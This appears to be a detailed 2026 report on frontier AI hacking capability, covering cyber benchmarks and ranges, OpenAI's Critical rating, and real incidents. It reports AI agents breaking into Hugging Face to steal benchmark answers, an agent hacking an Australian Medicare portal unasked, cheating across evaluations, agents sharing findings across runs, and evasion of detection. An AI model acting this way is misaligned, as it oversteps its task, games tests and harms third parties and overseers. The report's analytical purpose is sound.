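The testing company Irregular built a benchmark that is closer to this situation. *FrontierCyber* describes the targets as real phones, routers, databases and other products, set up much as their owners would use them. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. To prove it has succeeded, the model must recover a hidden value that it can reach only by breaking in. Some challenges use older versions of products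 with known flaws, so solving one doesn't always mean finding a new flaw.

Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark, since products change and later scores would not be comparable:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

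Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it, using signs such as the product's complexity and how closely others have already examined it. Those predictions look rough, because both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on Medium or Hard.

The seven Elite challenges, all of which Astra failed, are probably harder than the Hard ones. If they were no harder, and success on each were independent, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven (0.61 to the seventh power). But Astra may still be able to solve some challenges at the Elite level, since a model that could solve one in five would fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

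Some of Astra's successful exploits used previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One ran code on the server of a popular database system and worked on the latest release. Astra also exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular estimated that each successful solution across its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

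### Is GPT-6 Astra "Critical"?

OpenAI rates Astra Critical, the highest level on its own scale. A Critical model must be able to either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so.

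Astra's most striking result, a score of 100% on ExploitBench, is weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been working on, recalled a different published one, and used that.

OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, although some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all. The fall from 100% to 39% is only a rough measure of how much Astra had memorised, because the newer test also involves official releases of Chrome and its scoring may be stricter. According to a footnote on OpenAI's launch page, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly hit a limit of 300 turns and scored 11.5% with fewer limits, which reduces Astra's advantage from about seven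 times to about three and a half. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

The best evidence comes from longer trials against a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release. That took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in both cases.

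The exploits in these trials got past defences that were absent from the Firefox tests, the V8 tests and Irregular's browser challenge. But outsiders cannot check the results, because OpenAI has withheld the products' names while their makers work on fixes.

They also cover only one browser and one operating system, while OpenAI's condition refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI has some further evidence from an internal test of 22 pieces of software like those it uses itself. Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI describes that software as a first layer of protection, with stronger barriers behind it. Whether Astra meets the condition depends on how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI has not published a number.

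Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not contradict the rating, since a model can defeat many hardened systems and still fail against the best defended. Irregular also fixes a budget of time or tokens for each challenge. If its budgets were smaller than 41 hours with 64 helpers, Astra may have failed on some targets that it could have beaten with a larger one. Irregular has not defined "fully hardened", so it is hard to know whether OpenAI's browser would have qualified.

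The Critical rating is a reasonable precaution, because a company that waited for proof that its model could break into every kind of target would apply its strictest safeguards too late. But the public evidence shows only that Astra can defeat some very well-defended products when it has source code, plenty of computing power and no safeguards. Few attackers have all three, and the version that OpenAI released in September refuses even to write a proof of concept for a flaw.

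## Can models carry out a whole intrusion without help?

Models can carry out a whole intrusion without help in simulated networks, at least when they start with some access and nobody is watching for intruders. At the start of 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a much harder simulated attack on every attempt, at a median cost of $168.

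### What a long operation demands

An exploit gets an attacker past one obstacle. An intrusion can involve dozens of obstacles on many machines, and the attacker does not know in advance what most of them will be. An agent carrying out an intrusion therefore has to choose what to try next and abandon approaches that aren't working. It also has to keep track of what it has learned over hours of work, because a password found on the first machine may not be useful until the tenth. When a command fails or a tool breaks, it has to work out what went wrong instead of repeating the mistake.

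The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, said early in the year that models "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, as quoted by the technology news site TechInformed. Agents in the research it reviewed had issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors until a person stepped in. The report said that AI could help a human attacker at many separate steps, but that nobody had reported an attack carried out by AI alone from start to finish. The lack of such reports is evidence about what attackers have been seen to do, and only indirect evidence about what models can do.

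Earlier tests had given mixed results. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the best systems succeeded in half of the multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which followed in April, estimates 20 hours.

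The earlier paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no technical skill, improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budget.

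With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about 16 steps on average. Its ten runs ranged from 11 steps to 22, according to Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the work, so the step count overstates how close a partial run came to success.

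Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The results since then are:

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from an early report by gentic.news and AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference of one run matters little, because with only ten attempts per model, even the improvement from three completions to six could be luck.

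Mythos Preview's average was higher than Opus 4.6's mainly because some runs got past the difficult part and then finished, which the averages alone don't show. If three of its ten runs reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Most runs still got stuck at about the same point.

A small gain in reliability can produce a jump like this, because failures compound even more over 32 steps than over the seven stages of an intrusion. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that eventually got past each one 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its runs. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a model can fail at nearly all whole operations shortly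 before it becomes good at them.

Bowley thought that the April results were less alarming than they sounded. He estimated that Mythos Preview would cost $2,900 to $3,500 per successful attack, counting failed runs, while a human expert working for 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625 and succeed reliably. The comparison is rough because he had to assume the cost of a run, and with AISI's longer estimate of 20 hours, the human would cost about as much as the model. It also went out of date quickly. On Bowley's assumptions, a model that succeeds six times in ten instead of three costs half as much per success, or $1,450 to $1,750.

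Other models soon reached the same level. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the range in government testing, and that four publicly available closed models had already done so. The best two of those four succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test range had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the test did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms.

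### The industrial range

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than the first. The most recent models in AISI's paper, up to February 2026, completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three, but they were the first to complete any steps reliably.

Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office computing, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version of the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Because the later version did better on both Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, the improvement seems less likely to be luck than if it had appeared on The Last Ones alone.

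Both versions had the same name. As AISI points out, a developer can substantially improve a model without announcing a new one, which can make earlier test results out of date.

### Time horizons

Two ranges are too few to measure a trend, so AISI also uses a larger collection of self-contained tasks, such as figuring out how an unfamiliar program works or breaking into a website. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts, however long the model itself takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

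If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model with a horizon of *H* today will have a successor, *t* months later, with a horizon of

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time, *d*, was 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the old rate and about 94 minutes at the new one.

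Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. AISI's collection includes six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so at five, and at the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer use the collection to find where these models would start to fail. AISI did not publish a new doubling time and said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It later described their results as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

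The February estimate was fairly robust, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from tests of general software engineering run by METR, a research non-profit.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. Experts had made timed attempts at only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

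A model with a long time horizon may still fail to complete a long intrusion. Mythos Preview never failed the 8- to 12-hour tasks, but even its later version, with a token budget forty times as large, failed four times in ten on The Last Ones, a cyber range that takes an expert 14 to 20 hours. The extra hours may explain part of this, and the kind of work probably explains the rest. A self-contained task keeps the model on one problem, while a range requires it to use what it learns on one machine when it moves to the next.

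### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy because its existing ranges were becoming too easy. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to test whether models could find and use a way through a well-designed company network when nobody had deliberately left one. The work took five months. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security.

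The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and permissions, one each for the company's corporate, management and research computers. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. Each model started on a computer connected to this network, without any login details. AISI gave it one goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and did not tell it how.

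The models had no internet access. Earlier in the year, AISI had allowed internet access in some tests to give agents the same resources as an attacker. In a few runs, agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI then paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

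| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to the normal cost of an attempt than this run, which made the headlines. Some news coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, which doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

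Even the median cost, $168, would pay for only about an hour of a human expert's time at the rates Bowley used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed for The Last Ones, so the newer models did not succeed simply because AISI let them use more tokens.

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so twelve straight successes do not prove that a model will always succeed. The larger uncertainty is how the model would do on a different network, since every run was against the same one.

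AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The International AI Safety Report had found these abilities lacking about ten months earlier. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, even though half of its solutions took more than 42 hours.

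"We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

### How much the setup helped

Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than AISI had intended. Most importantly, a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, when they were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. They still had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

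Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy properly tested initial access, the second of Booz Allen's seven stages. The exploits described in the previous section suggest that the strongest models could often manage that stage too, but AISI has not shown one model carrying out a whole intrusion in a single run. It plans to test two starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside.

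AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The software dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the most recent patches, but many real organisations are also slow to install patches.

AISI tested all three models on the same range, so the setup does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded. It does affect how hard the test was, and so how significant a success is. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the true difference between the models may be smaller than the difference between no successes and a perfect score.

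Other features could have made the task easier or harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a real company. An attacker would have fewer ways in, but also less to search through. Zorz reports that AISI said a network without any cloud services is unusual today. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

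AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for several reasons. Lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could also have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which is how many attackers would probably use them.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. Its evidence concerns the second of OpenAI's two criteria, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. The models had only a general goal, as the criterion requires, and AISI judged their methods to be original. It is more debatable whether the target was hardened, given the configuration mistake and the missing protections. The evidence also covers only one target, while the criterion refers to targets in the plural.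 The result is good evidence for the rating, and the browser and operating-system exploits that OpenAI reported strengthen the case, but it would not be conclusive on its own.

### More scenarios, and the problem of stealth

A test on one network can exaggerate the difference between two models, because a single obstacle can make one fail completely while the other succeeds. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is a useful check because it has ten scenarios, each a multi-stage operation in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra 59%. That is a large improvement in one generation, but smaller than the one AISI found.

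GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Since its average was only 59%, it must have failed fairly often at operations it could complete. An attacker who can retry or has many possible targets would care more about the number of scenarios it can complete than about the average.

The ability that did not improve was evasion, which means avoiding detection. Irregular tests it in a separate set of 22 short exercises called Atomic Challenges:

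| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It had a perfect record in the first two categories, so the two challenges it never solved must both have involved evasion. With so few challenges, a couple of very difficult ones could hold the score down and hide progress on the rest. But the model gained only one percentage point here while improving sharply at nearly everything else, which suggests that stealth does not automatically improve with other hacking skills.

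AISI's ranges cannot show how stealthy the models are. In Zero Energy, the models had to get past automatic protective software, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove intruders. A model could set off any number of alerts for 15 hours without anyone responding, so it had little reason to avoid detection. Its behaviour is poor evidence of how stealthy it could have been if AISI had told it that being noticed would end the run.

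## How far do test results carry over to real networks?

Test results carry over well to real systems with weak defences. In 2026, AI agents broke into several such systems without anyone intending it, during tests or ordinary research tasks, and some of the owners found out only when the developer told them. There is much less evidence about networks whose defenders are actively looking for intruders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the only victim known to have caught the agents itself, and it did so after they had reached private data.

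### Where tests are too easy

Most simulated networks have no security team. In a company that has one, any step of an intrusion might set off an alarm, and someone could then cut off the intruder's access. Even a small risk of this at each step adds up over a long operation, so a model with a perfect score on an undefended network could still fail often on a defended one. Suppose a model could carry out all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company, without a technical failure. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, it would finish only 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). With a 2% chance, it would finish 52% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real alarms don't come at an even rate and a slow team may respond after the data has gone.

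The tests don't penalise noise either, and GPT-6 Astra's evasion scores suggest that it would often fail to stay hidden even if it tried.

Models also usually get a head start in tests. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network, and a configuration mistake gave agents a similar advantage in Zero Energy. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of the browser and operating system it attacked. A real attacker often has to get in from outside without seeing the source code.

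People who design a puzzle or a cyber range normally include a way to solve it, so a model that keeps looking has something to find. A real network may contain no route that the model could use. Zero Energy and Irregular's FrontierCyber largely avoid this problem because their builders planted no flaws. Simulated networks are also small, which probably makes them easier on balance.

Cheating can also inflate scores. If the testers don't notice, a model that gets the answer by an unintended route can score a point without having the skill the test is meant to measure. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

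### Where tests make models look weaker than they are

Testers limit how many tokens a model can use, but an attacker determined to get into one network can keep going past that limit. Models were still improving on The Last Ones when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to be progressing.

Testers also spend little time adapting a model to each target, while a criminal group could spend months tuning its software for one kind of victim. Testers usually test agents separately, too. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents from supposedly separate runs shared what they had found. OpenAI thinks this took their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

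For many criminals, the most important difference is probably that a test has a fixed target, whereas a criminal who wants money can try one company after another. If a model could break into only one network in a hundred, an attacker who used it on 300 networks would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

The two sets of biases may not cancel out, because they matter differently to different attackers. Tests without defenders probably exaggerate a model's value to a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry and has to get past whatever defences that ministry has. An extortionist can avoid well-defended companies, so a low success rate on a hard range may understate the model's value to the extortionist.

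### Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion into a real network began during a test of exploit building. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with reduced safeguards. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and login details for its internal messaging system. They used zero-days, and they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers within about a day of first running code there.

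OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that the abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". It added that models can find and use new ways into real systems without source code, so they can do without at least that one of the usual head starts. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", meaning well-protected systems that serve real users.

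The word "hardened" is open to question because there is no agreed threshold for it. Hugging Face was running a live service with a security team, so it was a more realistic target than any of AISI's ranges, but one company's servers are a small sample. The account also comes from the developer itself, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate it.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos, a company that sells security products, argued instead that the breach was more about containing a model than about attackers, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. The zero-days are evidence against the claim about basics, since nobody can install a patch that doesn't exist. But monitoring is one of those basics, and the claim is supported by the fact that Hugging Face's staff and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and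 stopped it. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days after the attacking agents first ran code on its servers and four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. Detection limited the damage but didn't prevent it, because the attacking agents had already reached some of the test solutions they were looking for.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach shows that a model can fail a test and still contribute to a real attack. The model never solved Zero Energy, but its agents reproduced one of the exploits used on Hugging Face and copied private data. They had help from the internal research model, which did most of the work, and from other agents, which had already found the way in. An attacker could arrange the same kind of help.

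### Easier targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations:

- Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 got into the infrastructure of a security company.
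- An internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

The models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so the systems they entered were probably poorly protected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. This is better evidence of weak monitoring than of stealth, because Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they mostly acted as though they were.

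Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also said the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what the models did in these incidents. If so, these safeguards would limit which attackers can use the ability, but the underlying models still have it.

Opus 4.7 could not use any of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, yet it got into a real company's database. ExploitBench tests models on software that skilled engineers have spent years protecting. Many real systems are far easier to attack, so a low score on a hard benchmark gives the people who run them little reassurance.

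One break-in after a scan of 9,000 targets is poor evidence that the model could enter a typical network, but it would be enough for a criminal who didn't care whose network it was.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in September the government had no evidence of a wider compromise but was still investigating.

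The portal held non-sensitive information, so it may have had weaker protection than the agency's other systems. Services Australia learned of the intrusion twelve weeks after it happened, when staff read an email that OpenAI had sent in September.

The same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Such failures rarely become public, so nobody can work out a success rate from the known cases.

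By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them months after they happened. Not all were intrusions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it.

In August, Meta reported a similar incident in which one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service during testing (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). The case matters mainly because it shows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not the only ones with this ability.

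AISI's own tests produced further incidents after it gave agents live internet access. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 incidents AISI identified and that another laboratory's models were responsible for the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's testing. An unauthorised action is not necessarily a successful break-in, so these incidents are weaker evidence of which defences the models can defeat.

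### Trials by defenders

Defenders can use models to attack their own systems, which is a more deliberate way to learn what the models can do in practice than relying on accidents.

AISI spent two weeks testing models on a copy of the cloud platform that its researchers use. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and detection systems as the live version. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three approaches: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent explore the platform alone, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

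Both the independent agent and the researcher working with a model found a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole route for less than £150 in tokens. This is good evidence that the ability to chain steps together, which AISI measures on its ranges, carries over to a real platform, but it is no evidence that a model could get in from outside.

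Reviewing the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the system prevented the attack. A model can therefore look more dangerous when reviewing code than when it has to make an attack work.

The exercise also gives some rare evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the independent agent's activity as a security event, so an organisation with only that system might have missed the attack entirely. More advanced monitoring identified some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as unusual, which would have given an organisation a chance to respond. The exercise did not test whether a security team would have understood those alerts and removed the agent before it reached the data.

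The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, ran a larger British trial. Teams at nine public organisations used frontier models to scan already published government code for flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Centre's report, gives a total of 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let outsiders run their own code. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

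The total of 407 includes weaknesses that staff already knew about and had guarded against, so it is not a count of new ways into government systems. People also checked the results, and the models did not attack live networks. The trial is strong evidence that the models' ability to find flaws carries over from benchmarks to working public services, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could use those flaws to complete an intrusion.

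The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also found that many leading and slightly weaker models scanned code about equally well when the teams had organised the work properly. Fort had argued much the same from his tests of small models, though unlike the government, he had a product to sell.

### Defended networks

The evidence firmly supports the claim that current models, running without their usual safeguards, can break into some weakly defended real systems without human direction. Models from several developers have done so, including one that did poorly on a hard exploit benchmark, although they were not trying to attack real organisations. The evidence also supports the claim that models can extend their access once inside a real platform.

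The Hugging Face case is the main evidence for the stronger claim that agents can break into the live systems of a technology company with its own security team. It shows that a group of agents with unusually large computing budgets can do this, although the defenders eventually stopped them. One case is not enough to estimate how often such agents would succeed.

No one has publicly tested whether a model could stay inside an actively defended network long enough to finish a planned operation. The agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test. An attacker who wanted to spy for months would have needed to avoid detection for much longer, but one who only wanted to steal data might have needed no more time than the agents had.

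In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, but Zero Energy still has nobody responding to intrusions. A test with a live security team should measure whether the model reached its final goal and what it took before the defenders removed it.

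## What have attackers been seen doing with AI?

Attackers have used AI at every stage of an intrusion, and in a few campaigns AI agents did most of the technical work. Where enough detail is public to tell, people still chose the targets and either directed the agents themselves or built the system that directed them. Most of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were familiar to defenders. The clearest change over the year to December 2026 was in who used agents this way. At the start, the main example was a suspected state espionage group, and by the end criminals were doing it with software that anyone could download.

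### The first large campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers, technology companies and government agencies. They got into "a small number" of them. Anthropic estimated that AI agents working independently had done 80 to 90% of the work.

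Anthropic thinks Claude mapped the victims' systems and chose what to probe next without waiting for instructions, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). In one victim's network, Claude reportedly exploited a weakness, collected login details, used them to reach further systems and gathered tens of thousands of internal records. Anthropic thinks people set the overall strategy and directed the last step, copying the data out.

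Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* judges how much Claude did from the pace of the activity and the volume and patterns of requests. This is a sensible way to tell whether a person was typing each command, but it doesn't measure how important each part of the work was. Choosing 30 targets and deciding what to steal might take very little of an operation's time, yet the campaign could not have happened without those decisions. Anthropic could see the activity because the hackers were using its service, but outsiders have not been able to examine the logs.

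### One operator and nine agencies

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 that involved much less autonomy. A single capable operator directed every stage, using ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to survey hundreds of servers and revise exploits more quickly. Claude Code initially refused to help with reconnaissance, but 40 minutes later it was carrying out live attacks.

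Nine agencies is a lot for one person to breach, and CSIS judged that the operator could not have achieved nearly as much without AI. That is plausible, but CSIS was summarising the case rather than investigating it, and nobody knows how many agencies the same person would have breached without AI. The case suggests that an attacker can gain a great deal from AI without handing over control.

### What 832 banned accounts wanted

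These two cases became known because they were unusual. To see what more ordinary attackers were doing, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Purpose for which the account used AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences, by any method | 84.4% |
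| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised system | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher-level rights, or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving between systems in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack, especially writing malicious software and making it harder to detect. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network they had already entered, which is the kind of work it did in the espionage campaign.

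Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, attackers used Claude less often to develop tools or write phishing messages, and more often to look for accounts inside a network and to automate the removal of data.

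This looks like a real shift from preparing attacks towards carrying them out, but its size is uncertain. Guru and colleagues accept that Anthropic's detection may have improved. The scoring could also exaggerate the trend, because a more capable model can contribute more to the same request. Changes in what people asked for are better evidence because they don't depend on the score. These changes were fairly small. For example, requests to search for accounts inside networks rose by 8.9%.

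Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their sample cannot establish that. The researchers picked these 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic had banned, because they had enough detail to classify. The sample leaves out anyone who used another company's model.

The espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The hackers were unusual in having an agent link the stages of an attack, which a defender who judged attackers by the variety of their methods would have missed.

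### Has anyone attacked with a zero-day that AI found?

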